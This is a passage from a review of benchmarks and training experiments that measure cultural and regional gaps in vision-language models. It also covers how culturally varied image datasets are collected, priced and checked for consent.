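Two other tests from 2024, CVQA and GlobalRG, make different comparisons. CVQA has 10,374 questions from 30 countries and includes languages other than English. Its questions are multiple-choice, so a country can look difficult because its wrong options are more plausible. GlobalRG has 3,591 items and two tasks. In the first, models search for pictures of universal concepts, such as weddings, from 50 countries and aim to return culturally varied results. In the second, they locate culture-specific objects in pictures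 from 15 countries. A model could return varied pictures of weddings without being able to identify the customs they show, so success on the first task is little evidence of knowledge about cultural practices.

### Different questions, different regional gaps

GIMMICK, a benchmark covering 144 countries, shows how much regional differences in model performance depend on the question asked. Schneider and colleagues built it from UNESCO's records of 728 cultural practices, such as Yuki-tsumugi, a Japanese technique for making silk fabric. They tested 31 models, 20 of which could process images.

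On 2,233 questions about images, the largest open models averaged 24.0% for Western Europe and North America and 9.3% for sub-Saharan Africa. GPT-4o, the best model, scored 31.6% for the Western region and 25.4% overall. When asked to describe a practice, GPT-4o scored 53.7 out of 100 for the Western region and 43.7 for sub-Saharan Africa, but regional differences were minor when models had to name the practice.

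Differences between regions were also minor when models chose a practice's country of origin from a list. When models chose the region of origin, the ranking was mostly reversed, and they did worse on Western practices than on those from sub-Saharan Africa, Arab countries or Latin America. Schneider and colleagues suggest that non-Western practices may have more distinctive names and appearances. The list of regions could also contribute, because it separates Western from Eastern Europe, so the wrong answers for many Western practices include a similar region.

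A model can identify where a practice comes from by its name alone. For example, it can connect "Yuki-tsumugi" with Japan even if it has learned nothing about silk. A model can therefore have high accuracy on origins but poor accuracy on the detailed questions.

The topics that models handle best also vary between tests. On GIMMICK's image questions, proprietary models got 30% right for food but only 8% for rituals. On CulturalVQA, GPT-4o did best on rituals, at about 63%. The finding that rituals are harder than food therefore applies only to GIMMICK's questions, and findings about regions may likewise apply only to the test that produced them.

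Telling the models which country a picture came from raised their accuracy by about half in most regions, and nearly doubled it for some large models on pictures from sub-Saharan Africa. This suggests that the models got some answers wrong because they didn't recognise the setting. However, a larger relative improvement can still leave a wider gap, because doubling an accuracy of 9% adds 9 points, while increasing one of 24% by half adds 12.

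GIMMICK averages only 15 or 16 image questions per country, and Schneider and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about single countries. Its breadth is useful for comparing large regions, but a model's score on the questions for one country, such as Kenya, would mean little.

### Wording, language and judges

All the results above except CVQA's come from tests in English, and a correct answer is often a local word with several possible spellings. GIMMICK's main scoring accepts an answer only if it begins with the expected text, which could penalise regions where such words are common. When Schneider and colleagues used GPT-4o as a more lenient judge, scores rose but the regional pattern stayed the same, so spelling is probably not its main cause.

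Wording can still decide whether an individual answer is marked correct. One CulturalVQA question asks what type of glass Turkish people use for the pictured drink. The expected answer is "slim-waisted glass", and Awal and colleagues count GPT-4o's answer, "tulip glass", as a failure because that is also a kind of beer glass. But English speakers often describe Turkish tea glasses as tulip-shaped, so the model may have known which glass it was. Asking the same question in Turkish and English, and accepting all the usual names in each, would help to separate knowledge of the custom from knowledge of the glass's English name.

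A model used as a judge can also be biased towards a region. In *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to write critiques of artworks from six traditions. Thirteen scored higher on Western art than on non-Western art. The judge was Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models tested. If it is better at interpreting Western art, it may underrate a good critique of a Korean painting.

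Yu and colleagues reduced this risk by giving the judge an expert's critique of each artwork for comparison. They also adjusted the scores to match human ratings, but used one curve for all six traditions. Such a curve can correct scores that are too high overall, but not scores that are too high only for Western art.

### Separating recognition from knowledge

When a model fails a CulturalVQA question, it may not have recognised the object, or it may have recognised it without knowing the relevant fact. Evaluators can separate these explanations with a paired design, asking for the same fact once with the object's name and once with only its picture.

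*Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues, October 2026) introduces CulturalBind, a benchmark with 3,216 images of 1,090 things, including foods, instruments and festivals, from 14 regions. One question is "In which region is the nadaswaram commonly played at weddings?" The paired version shows the instrument and replaces its name with "this wind instrument".

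| Model | Question gives the name | Question relies on the image | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 32.4% | 23.9% | 8.5 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.2% | 33.7% | 18.5 points |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 38.9% | 20.1% | 18.8 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.7% | 40.2% | 27.5 points |

Accuracy dropped by about 8 to 28 points across all 11 models. To test whether the images were distracting the models, Nikandrou and colleagues gave three of them both the name and the image. Their accuracy was 0.4 to 2.1 points higher than with the name alone, so the drop for at least those three came from having to recognise the object.

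GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped the most, but it was also the highest to begin with. GPT-5.2 kept 59% of its original accuracy, while InternVL3.5 38B kept only 52%. How the test was built probably added to GPT-5.2's drop, because Nikandrou and colleagues removed questions that it could answer without the image, including any it could guess from a phrase such as "this wind instrument". The other models could still benefit from questions that only they could guess.

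Increasing model size improved factual knowledge more than object recognition. From the smallest to the largest version of Gemma 3, the share of things the model could describe from their names rose by about 29 points, while recognition from images rose by 11. For Qwen3-VL, the gains were 21 points and less than 2. Adding text knowledge alone is therefore unlikely to close the gap on image questions.

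Models did best on North America, followed by Western Europe and East Asia, but the comparison is rough because the dataset has only 19 items from North America. If a model tends to recognise either all the pictures of an item or none of them, a score of 60% on 19 items has a 95% confidence interval of about ±22 points. Another limitation is that the dataset's facts come from English Wikipedia, which covers some cultures in much more detail than others.

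De Leon, Ouchi and Sakti (2026), in *Tanawpamana*, found a similar gap within a single country. They asked seven models which part of the Philippines each of 499 heritage sites is in, giving the site's name in one version of the question and a photograph in the other. The models did better with the names. Both versions cover the same sites and have the same four possible answers, so differences in the sites' fame or location cannot explain the result.

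### Pairs that differ in one detail

In September 2026, *NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models know what someone's behaviour means, rather than facts about objects. It used 3,272 pairs of images from 16 countries. One pair shows a plate with four koi and a plate with three. The model sees one image at a time, along with the country's name, and labels the behaviour as culturally significant, inappropriate or neutral. It gets credit for a pair only if it labels both images correctly.

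Pair scoring is stricter because a model has to detect the detail that changes the meaning. The two images in a pair always have different labels, so a model that gives both the same label gets one image right but the pair wrong. A model that is right on 60% of images could be right on anywhere from 20% to 60% of pairs, depending on how its errors are distributed across pairs. PaliGemma 2 3B labeled essentially every image culturally significant, which was often correct, but it got 0% of the pairs right.

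Random guessing would get one pair in nine right (11%), and six of the 21 models scored below that. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 25.3%, followed by the open model Qwen2.5-VL 7B at 23.0% and GPT-5.2 at 22.7%.

To locate the failures, Yerukola and colleagues first added a written description of the scene alongside the image, such as "A pair of chopsticks standing upright in a bowl of rice". They then removed the image and left only the description.

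| Input | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Average of the 12 leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 22.7% | 25.3% | 18.5% |
| Image and description | 37.8% | 32.7% | 27.5% |
| Description only | 45.3% | 40.8% | 32.4% |

Adding descriptions to the images improved results, so some failures came from not seeing or interpreting the relevant detail. Removing the images improved them further, whereas in CulturalBind, adding an image to a named object did no harm. But even with only a description, GPT-5.2 failed on more than half the pairs. Yerukola and colleagues conclude that judging the behaviour is the biggest obstacle.

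They call the description results generous upper bounds because a description both removes the need to recognize objects in the image and singles out the relevant one. The description was the prompt used to create or find the image, so it focuses on the chopsticks, while a photograph also contains bowls, tables and people. A longer description that did not single out the chopsticks would better show how much of the gain comes from each effect.

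The remaining failures may not all be due to missing knowledge either. In 64% of the pairs, the model has to distinguish culturally significant behaviour from neutral behaviour, a boundary that can be unclear. A model might know what a red envelope means in China and still consider a yellow one significant. Three annotators from the relevant country labelled each pair, and the researchers kept it only if most agreed, which removes the most doubtful cases. But the researchers report no human score on the same task, so it is unknown how close to 100% a well-informed person would get.

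The source of the images also affects the scores. Most were generated or edited with image generators, and only 7% of the pairs came from a search of real web images. Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 score of 58.4 on newly generated images and 37.0 on real ones, so its overall score is probably higher than it would be on users' photographs. The model would also score lower on a country with more real images in the set, even if it knew that country's customs as well as any other's.

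The results by country do not divide neatly between Western and non-Western countries. Of the 21 models, 17 scored below their own overall average on each of Kenya and India. But 15 also scored below their average on the United States, the same number as on each of China, Peru and Vietnam. Egypt, Brazil, France and Argentina were among the easiest countries.

All 21 models were tested on the same 92 American pairs, so their agreement adds little certainty to the American result. At an accuracy of 25%, the margin of error for 92 independent pairs is about ±9 points, and it is probably larger here because several pairs often illustrate the same custom. A different selection of American customs could easily change the ranking.

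## Training experiments that test whether standard scores mislead

Released models differ in size, design and training data at once, so regional comparisons rarely show why one model does better than another. Training experiments keep the design and the amount of training fixed and change only the data. They can also show how well scores on one test predict scores on another. Suppose a change of data raises a model's accuracy on ImageNet from 68% to 70% but lowers its accuracy on landmarks around the world from 49% to 44%. Anyone choosing by ImageNet score would pick the version that is worse at landmarks. One clear case like this shows that ImageNet accuracy can't stand in for landmark accuracy, at least for models of that kind. It doesn't show that either test is faulty, or that the two scores usually move in opposite directions.

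### English-only and global training data

Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) obtained roughly those figures in *No Filter*. They trained dual encoders of Google's SigLIP design on three versions of WebLI, a collection of captioned web images. The first had only images with English captions, like CLIP's training data. The second had captions in all languages. The third had the same images as the second, with every caption machine-translated into English.

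Every model processed 10 billion image-text pairs during training. Three models were trained per version, each from a different random starting point, because two runs on the same data give slightly different scores. The classification tests were zero-shot, meaning the models matched images with label names without training on examples from the test.

| Test | English only | Global | Global, translated |
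|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| COCO, finding the caption for an image | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% |
| COCO, finding the image for a caption | 42.9% | 38.1% | 37.8% |
| Google Landmarks | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Dollar Street | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| GeoDE | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| MaRVL, concepts chosen by speakers of five languages | 68.3% | 69.1% | 70.0% |

Models trained only on English data scored best on ImageNet and COCO and worst on the four culturally varied tests. They mistook some foreign landmarks for similar ones in English-speaking countries, such as Iran's Milad Tower for Canada's CN Tower.

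The evidence is strongest for the translated captions, which significantly improved all four culturally varied scores. With untranslated captions, the gains on Dollar Street and GeoDE were 0.3 and 0.2 points, within the variation between runs. Translation may have helped because the label names in these tests are in English.

Repeating the training also doesn't remove the random error that comes from the choice of test items. The landmark test has 1,542 images, so the margin of error for a difference between two models is at most about ±3.5 points if the images are independent. The 5.6-point gain on landmarks exceeds that. The 1.4-point gain on Dollar Street is less certain because many of its pictures come from the same homes and so aren't independent.

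On Dollar Street, the translated data reduced the gap between the richest and poorest homes from 32.5 to 27.4 points. Accuracy rose for South America and Africa but fell for North America and Europe.

Pouget and colleagues also tested the image encoders alone, by training a simple classifier to name the country where a GeoDE photograph was taken. With up to 25 example pictures per country, the classifier was right 23.2% of the time using the English-only encoder and 36.5% using the translated-data encoder. The classifier doesn't use label names, so the difference must come from how the encoders represent images. But a model can identify a country from the look of its kitchens without being able to identify the objects in them.

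The translated-data models did not show the same advantage on Crossmodal-3600, a multilingual test. With all captions in English or translated into it, the English-only models scored slightly but not significantly higher. Pouget and colleagues attribute this to the images, many of which are probably photos by tourists. Of the 100 pictures from the Arab world, 12 show cars.

### Getting the ImageNet score back

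Pouget and colleagues then combined English and translated global data in different orders and proportions, keeping the total amount of training the same.

| Training data | ImageNet | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 70.4% | 43.8% |
| Global only | 68.2% | 49.5% |
| Global, then English for the last sixth | 70.3% | 45.9% |
| English, then global for the last third | 68.4% | 49.2% |
| Mixed throughout, five parts English to one part global | 70.3% | 46.4% |
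| Mixed throughout, equal parts | 69.7% | 48.3% |

Finishing training on English data restored the ImageNet score and kept about two of the 5.6 points gained on landmarks. Mixing the data throughout training worked at least as well, but it requires training a model from scratch. Three of the models have almost the same ImageNet score, yet their landmark scores differ by up to 2.6 points.

Pouget and colleagues conclude that models trained first on English remain worse on the culturally varied tests even after further training on global data. Their results on landmarks support this only when the further training is short. When the last third of training used global data, the model nearly matched the one trained on global data throughout.

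### When translated captions help on ImageNet too

In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) found no such conflict. They started with 128 million image-text pairs from the web, about a third of them in English, and translated all the captions into English. They then used a separate network to score how well each caption matched its image, and kept the best matches. They trained a small CLIP model on each resulting dataset for the same number of steps.

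| Training captions | ImageNet | Image-text retrieval | GeoDE, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only, filtered | 28.3% | 27.8% | 66.6% |
| All languages, filtered | 31.6% | 28.2% | 68.8% |
| All languages, filtered and then translated | 30.4% | 26.8% | 66.8% |
| All languages, translated and then filtered | 32.9% | 29.6% | 70.9% |
| Second and fourth sets combined | 33.6% | 30.1% | 72.5% |

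The results depended on whether captions were translated before or after filtering. Translating after filtering lowered every score, probably because machine translation introduces errors. Translating first let many more images with originally non-English captions pass the filter, and these made up most of the selected data. GeoDE accuracy then rose in every region, by 5.5 points in Africa and 4.2 on average. The gains therefore came from the different images, not from having all the text in one language.

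Filtering explains part of the disagreement with Pouget and colleagues, who had removed little beyond sensitive content. When they repeated their comparison with a quality filter, using global data lowered the ImageNet score by 0.6 points instead of 2.1. It still lowered COCO scores by about 3 to 4 points, whereas Nguyen's retrieval score, which includes COCO, rose.

The amount of available English data probably matters too. Nguyen and colleagues had only 16 million good English pairs, so their English-only model saw each one about eight times, and new images from elsewhere helped more than further repetition. WebLI is far larger, so a non-English pair was more likely to replace an English one that the model had not yet seen.

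Translated captions also don't supply all the information that reporting bias leaves out. Kamath and colleagues tested a model from Nguyen's study on the kinds of reasoning that captions rarely express, and it did worse than a model trained on LAION's English captions. They conclude that speakers of all languages omit this information. But the LAION model probably had far more training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language.

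### Larger repetitions

*MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison at a larger scale with untranslated captions from the worldwide web, 44% of them in English. The results below are for its larger model.

| Training data | Pairs seen | ImageNet | Landmarks | Dollar Street | GeoDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13 billion | 80.4% | 52.8% | 37.2% | 93.4% |
| Worldwide | 13 billion | 79.5% | 65.8% | 37.2% | 94.3% |
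| Worldwide | 29 billion | 81.3% | 69.0% | 37.9% | 93.4% |

With equal amounts of training, ImageNet accuracy again fell, while landmark accuracy rose by 13 points. Dollar Street accuracy did not change, so the benefit did not extend to every test. After training on 29 billion worldwide pairs, about 13 billion of them in English, the model also beat the English-only model on ImageNet. A smaller model trained on the same 29 billion pairs still lost 0.7 points on ImageNet.

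Chuang and colleagues conclude that English and non-English data can help each other if the model is large enough and trained for long enough. But the 29-billion-pair run also used more than twice as much training, and they did not train an English-only model for that long. The extra training could therefore account for some or all of the 0.9-point gain on ImageNet. Each figure also comes from a single run.

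In a third set of experiments, extra training data had a benefit that ImageNet and COCO scores barely showed. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared training on 10 billion different image-text pairs, each seen ten times, with training on 100 billion, each seen once. For the largest model, the additional pairs raised ImageNet accuracy from 74.4% to 75.1% and left COCO scores about the same. Accuracy at identifying where Dollar Street photographs were taken rose from 40.9% to 46.3%.

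Accuracy in recognising what the photographs show improved much less, from 51.4% to 52.6% on Dollar Street and from 59.9% to 61.2% on landmarks. Wang and colleagues also report that the larger dataset reduced disparities, but the income gap on Dollar Street fell by 0.9 points for two model sizes and rose by 0.6 for the third, changes that could easily be due to chance.

Google's released model *SigLIP 2* follows Pouget's advice to combine English and multilingual data. One version identified the region of GeoDE photographs 44.4% of the time, up from 36.2% for the first SigLIP, and its Dollar Street accuracy rose from 52.1% to 55.2%. The gap between regions on GeoDE, like the income gap, shrank little or not at all. Google also changed the training method, so these results do not isolate the effect of the data.

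### How often the training data show a concept

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, looked for a pattern across individual concepts. They took 4,029 concepts from the labels, captions and prompts of 27 evaluation sets, and estimated how often each appeared in the data used to train CLIP models and image generators:

1. They searched the captions for the concept's words. For a concept of several words, a caption had to contain all of them.
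2. An image-tagging model checked which concepts were visible in each image.
3. They counted only the pairs that passed both checks. A caption about a dog on a hot day would pass the first check for "hot dog", but the picture should fail the second.

For the CLIP models, average accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of this count:

accuracy ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀(*f*),

where *f* is the number of matching pairs and *b* is the gain from ten times as many. If *b* is 10 points and a model is right 40% of the time on concepts with 100 pairs, it will be right on about 50% with 1,000 pairs and 60% with 10,000. Each further gain of 10 points takes ten times as much data.

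To test whether models do better on common concepts only because the training data contain near-copies of the test images, Udandarao and colleagues examined a model trained without the 50 million images most similar to the tests. Its accuracy was much lower, but it still did better on concepts that were more common in the training data.

Another explanation is that rare things are harder to recognise for reasons other than their rarity, as with a worm snake, which looks like many other snakes. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because the relationship also held for models trained on 30 million artificial image-text pairs with a different mix of concepts. But the study did not change the frequency of one concept while keeping everything else the same, so the formula may not predict exactly the effect of adding pictures of charcoal stoves.

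If the relationship holds, a test made of frequent concepts overstates how well a model does across concepts in general. For example, the formula above gives a score of 65% on a test split evenly between concepts with 10,000 pairs and concepts with 100,000. If these make up only a third of the concepts in the claimed domain, and the other two-thirds have about 100 pairs each, the average accuracy per concept across the domain is 48%. Udandarao and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of the concepts they counted in the training data were very rare relative to the size of the datasets.

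The overstatement is much smaller for a claim about everyday use if users rarely photograph the rare concepts. If those concepts make up 5% of users' pictures, expected accuracy is about 64%. Their share could be higher, though, because concepts that are rare on the web can be common in people's kitchens.

To test models directly on rare concepts, Udandarao and colleagues collected 130,000 images spread evenly across the 290 least frequent concepts, including eggnog and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on this set, called *Let It Wag!*, than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points, even though it has fewer labels to choose from. Among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet corresponded to about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap was smaller for models with higher ImageNet scores.

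*Let It Wag!* takes all its concepts from existing evaluation sets, so it cannot include any concept that all of those sets left out.

### The language mix of the text model

The experiments so far varied the image-text pairs, but a decoder model also contains a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. In *See It from My Perspective*, Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) tested whether the languages in that text affect how the combined model interprets images. They connected the same CLIP image encoder to either Llama 2, trained mostly on English, or Baichuan 2, trained on a balanced mix of English and Chinese. Each language model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens.

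They measured Western bias as the score on Western items divided by the score on East Asian items, so 1 means no difference. They used three tasks: naming everyday objects in Dollar Street photographs, answering questions about photographs, and predicting the emotion that most English-speaking or Chinese-speaking annotators felt when looking at an artwork. The results below cover the last two tasks.

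| Task and prompt language | With Llama 2 | With Baichuan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about photographs from English- and Chinese-speaking countries, Chinese prompt | 1.50 | 1.17 |
| Questions about photographs from a wider set of countries, Chinese prompt | 1.29 | 1.16 |
| Emotions about art, Chinese prompt | 1.82 | 1.16 |
| Emotions about art, English prompt | 2.20 | 1.98 |

Adding Chinese only at the later stage, when the model learned to connect images and text, did not consistently reduce the bias on photographs. Ananthram and colleagues therefore argue that developers have to address the bias early in training.

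A lower ratio doesn't necessarily mean better results for East Asia. A model that scores 60% on Western items and 40% on East Asian ones has a ratio of 1.5. If its Western score falls to 47% and its East Asian score stays the same, the ratio falls to about 1.17. The Western and East Asian questions about photographs also came largely from different benchmarks, so the ratio partly reflects how difficult each benchmark is. That matters less when comparing two models on the same questions. But Llama 2 and Baichuan 2 come from different developers and differ in more than their language mix, so comparing them is a less controlled test than training one design on two datasets.

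### What small runs cannot settle

The best dataset for a small model may not be the best for a large one. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that smaller language models learned more from filtered web text, while sufficiently large models with enough training did better with unfiltered text. The larger the model, the earlier this advantage appeared. Those models processed only text, but whether worldwide data reduced ImageNet accuracy also differed between Chuang's two model sizes.

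The training method may also lower a model's score on a standard test. *CultureCLIP* (2025) further trained CLIP on artificial images of cultural objects. The model's general scores held up with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Without LoRA, the model lost much of its general ability.

Most of these experiments also used dual encoders, whereas frontier systems are far larger decoder models. Wang and colleagues built decoder models from their image encoders and found no consistent gain from the larger datasets. But they grouped the decoder tests into general image understanding, reading text, multilingual tasks and satellite images, and did not measure cultural variety separately. It is therefore unknown whether the gains in identifying locations carry over to decoder models.

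Leading developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on frontier systems. Outsiders can still test a released model on both ImageNet-style and culturally varied datasets. This would show whether the model does worse on the varied ones, but not whether a different mix of training data would have helped.

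## What collecting larger and more varied sets requires

Outsiders can compare a model's results on standard and culturally varied items only if someone has built the varied set. Its makers must decide which groups the set should represent, which concepts to include, where to get the images, who writes and checks the items, and how many items to include for each group.

### Choosing a population and its concepts

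Many tests start from an English word list. In NLVR2 (2019), a model judges whether a statement about two photographs is true. According to *What Is Missing in Multilingual Visual Reasoning and How to Fix It* (2024), NLVR2's makers searched Google Images for terms derived from ImageNet's categories. Those categories come from WordNet, whose concepts fit North American or Western life better than life elsewhere.

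MaRVL uses the same task, but native speakers of Indonesian, Swahili, Tamil, Turkish and Mandarin Chinese chose concepts that reflected life in their own communities, found web images of them, and wrote statements about pairs of images. *Visually Grounded Reasoning across Languages and Cultures* (2021), which introduced MaRVL, argues that the concepts and images in earlier datasets are often neither salient nor typical outside Europe and North America.

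*CVLUE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted MaRVL's Chinese concepts for a larger test. Five native speakers had supplied five to ten concepts for each of 18 subject areas. The final list has 92 categories, including the erhu (a two-stringed fiddle), bok choy and the carrying pole. Of these, 22 do not appear in WordNet, so a search starting from WordNet would have missed almost a quarter of the list. Only 15 overlap with COCO.

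Five people is a small sample for such a large population. If 10% of Chinese speakers would name a particular concept, the chance that none of five randomly chosen speakers names it is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With 30 speakers, it falls to 4%. Asking 25 more people for a list takes very little work compared with collecting thousands of photographs, and no later step can add a concept that nobody listed.

The task also affects which concepts are included. CVLUE includes a test of locating objects in a picture, so Wang and colleagues removed concepts without clear boundaries, such as Taoism, and replaced the Mid-Autumn Festival with the moon cake. Locating a moon cake doesn't require knowledge of when people eat it. They also required images that were "commonly seen or representative in Chinese culture", which are two different criteria. Refrigerators are common in China, while the Terracotta Army is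 representative of its culture, and both are on the list. A score averaged over both kinds of image makes it hard to tell how accurate a model is on either.

Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GeoDE*, wanted to compare regions, so they needed concepts that exist everywhere. They looked for objects likely to differ in appearance between regions, dropped wild animals that some regions lack, and merged stupas, temples, churches, mosques and chapels into "religious building". The 40 categories allow a fair comparison of regions, but a model can get "religious building" right without distinguishing a stupa from a mosque. Because they chose objects likely to vary in appearance, the accuracy gap between regions on these categories is not an estimate of the gap for household objects in general.

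In MaRVL, speakers of each language chose the concepts, so the Swahili and Turkish items cover different ones. Each set reflects its own speakers, but a lower score for one language could mean only that its speakers chose harder concepts. A test could include one set of concepts shared by all regions, for comparing them, and a local set for each region, scored separately.

### Crawling, commissioning and generating images

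Web images are the cheapest to collect. Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of collecting images for Southeast Asia in *Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?*, the paper behind the SEA-VL dataset. About 85% of the images crawled from the web were culturally relevant, and crawling took less time and money than asking people in the region for photographs. Generated images were unreliable and often got local traditions wrong. The project gathered 1.28 million relevant images in all.

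If 85% of crawled images are relevant, collecting 1,090 relevant ones means crawling about 1,280, which is little extra work. But images can each be relevant without being representative as a set. A thousand pictures of famous temples, for example, could all be relevant to a region and still show nothing of how people there cook.

Commissioning photographs gives more control. For GeoDE, Ramaswamy and colleagues hired the data company Appen, which had more than 4,500 workers take new pictures of specified objects with its phone app. Workers could submit up to three photographs per object type, each of a different object. Appen staff checked every image. The 61,940 images cost $1.08 each, or about $67,000 in total, not counting the researchers' time. Only 0.78% of the images contained identifying information.

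The instructions affected which photos workers sent. Objects had to be well lit, in the foreground, unblurred and unobstructed, and fill at least 25% of the picture. Those rules would exclude the photo of a half-cropped kettle that a blind person might take. Workers sent few photos of stoves until the researchers defined the word as "any cooking surface either electric, gas, induction". That solved the shortage, but a worker who took the definition literally would not send a photo of a charcoal stove.

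Professional and volunteer photographers took pictures of homes for Dollar Street and recorded each household's monthly income. The version released in 2022 has 38,479 images from 63 countries. *Annotations on a Budget* (2024) reports a median of 407 images per country, but India supplied 4,704 and Canada only 45. Dollar Street's 291 topics include "most loved item" and "things I wish I had", which suit a portrait of family life but have no correct answer in an object-recognition test, so later users have removed them.

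Commissioned sets can still differ greatly from one another. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 13 objects found in both GeoDE and Dollar Street. A classifier needed 3,000 GeoDE images to recognise Dollar Street images as well as one trained on 250 Dollar Street images. On GeoDE images, a classifier trained on all 4,788 Dollar Street images did worse than one trained on 250 GeoDE images. They conclude that GeoDE's images are more useful for training. The results also suggest that a few hundred images from the source a classifier will be used on can be more useful than thousands from elsewhere, even when both sources span the world.

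### What a local source leaves out

Using a local platform does not guarantee a balanced set. *ChinaHeritaQA*, a June 2026 test about China's World Heritage sites, started with more than 50,000 pictures found by searching the Chinese social network Weibo for all 60 sites. Removing blurry pictures, maps, tickets, souvenirs, selfies and any image with an identifiable face left 2,279 images, fewer than 5%, showing 51 of the sites. These images were used to create 14,133 multiple-choice questions.

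Shanxi province and the city of Chongqing supply 1,812 and 1,565 of these questions. Together that is 24% of the total, although the paper's discussion of limitations gives nearly 40%. Shandong, which has Mount Tai and the temple of Confucius, supplies fewer than 100. Visitors post photos of photogenic places, and wooden buildings from some dynasties have not survived. A model's score on this set therefore depends partly on how well it knows the places Weibo users like to share.

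Three college-educated native speakers answered 350 of the questions and got 67.3% right, while the best model, Qwen3-VL 8B, averaged 81.5% on the full set. The three people agreed on which dynasty a building came from only 16% of the time, so most people who grow up in China evidently don't learn to date a temple from a photograph. Native speakers are the right judges of what is familiar or appropriate in daily life, but historians should write and check a test about architectural history.

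### Consent, payment and who can take part

Photographs of people bring further requirements, including consent. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes FHIBE, which Sony built to test computer vision for bias. It has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Of 27 earlier datasets used for similar tests, only four mentioned consent, and the makers of seven had withdrawn them.

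Everyone shown in FHIBE agreed to the use of their image for evaluating AI. They can withdraw at any time and keep their payment, and Sony has promised to replace withdrawn images as far as possible. The team used an image generator to paint over bystanders, licence plates and similar details, then checked each picture by hand. Vendors had to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment to the people photographed was 12 times that minimum.

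| Set | Images | Reported cost | Cost per image | What the cost covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoDE | 61,940 | about $67,000 | $1.08 | Photographs and checking |
| CVLUE | about 30,000 | about RMB 550,000 | about RMB 18 | The whole project, including annotation for four tasks |
| FHIBE | 10,318 | about $758,500 | about $74 | Photographs, checking, legal work and a data platform |

FHIBE's cost per image depends on what is included. Vendors supplied 28,703 images for about $308,500, or $10.75 each. Quality checks, legal services and the platform added about $450,000. The total comes to $74 per released image, excluding the salaries of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project at some point over two to three years. The cost is also not directly comparable with GeoDE's, because FHIBE includes detailed outlines of bodies and faces. Much of the $450,000 would not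 rise tenfold if the dataset were ten times larger.

Rules that protect participants also limit who can take part. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) report in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that the project excluded residents of mainland China, of countries under US sanctions, and of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington. Those four states have about 27% of the US population. All materials were in English, and participants had to pass a short English test. The English requirement helps ensure that people understand what they sign, but it excludes most of the world's adults.

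The number of people matters as well as the number of images. FHIBE has about six images per main participant. If a model's results on images of the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5, and the 10,318 images provide about as much information as 4,100 images of different people. Photographing someone a seventh time is cheaper than recruiting a new participant, but it adds less information.

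### Quotas and what arrives

Sony asked its vendors for roughly equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry. The vendors delivered too many images of young people and of people of African and Asian ancestry. Hutiri and Hoag explain that the team randomly removed images from the over-full groups, so not all of the 18,385 unreleased images had been rejected. The set was still uneven after these removals.

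| Region | FHIBE | COCO (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 44.7% | 3.0% |
| Asia and Oceania | 40.6% | 11.4% |
| Europe | 4.4% | 34.2% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| North America | 6.0% | 48.3% |

FHIBE reverses COCO's skew. Only 4.4% of its images, about 450, come from Europe, so it is a weak test of how well models work there. Lower-middle-income economies supply 71.5% of the images, but low-income economies supply only 0.3%, or about 30. The large African share therefore includes almost nothing from the continent's poorest countries.

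Quotas by language pose a different difficulty, because on a fixed budget each additional language leaves fewer items for the others. Crossmodal-3600 has 100 photographs for each of 36 languages, taken where people speak that language. Describing every photograph twice in all 36 languages required about 259,000 captions. CVQA has 10,374 questions, or about 346 for each of its 30 countries. Under the assumptions that require 1,090 items to detect a five-point gap, the smallest detectable gap would be about 9 points with 346 items and about 18 with 100. Both sets are useful for studying many languages together, but only large differences between two languages would be detectable.

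GeoDE came closest to its quotas, with an average of 258 images for each combination of object and region, because workers received requests for specific objects. But Ramaswamy and colleagues chose the three or four countries in each region partly based on where Appen had participants. Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa supply most of the African images, so equal regional totals do not mean that each region is well covered.

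### Checking items and reporting results

CVLUE trained each annotator on 50 images until every answer was correct. Annotators then worked through packages of items, which a senior inspector reviewed. Finally, four of the project's researchers examined 10% to 25% of each package and returned it for correction unless more than 97% of that sample was right. The question-answering task alone took 108 annotators and 12 senior inspectors, and the project lasted six months.

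This rule is more likely to pass a bad package when the sample is small. Suppose 5% of the items in a package are wrong. If the researchers check 100 items and allow at most two errors, the package passes about 12% of the time. If they check 20 and allow none, it passes about 36% of the time. They therefore need to check a larger fraction of a small package to get the same protection.

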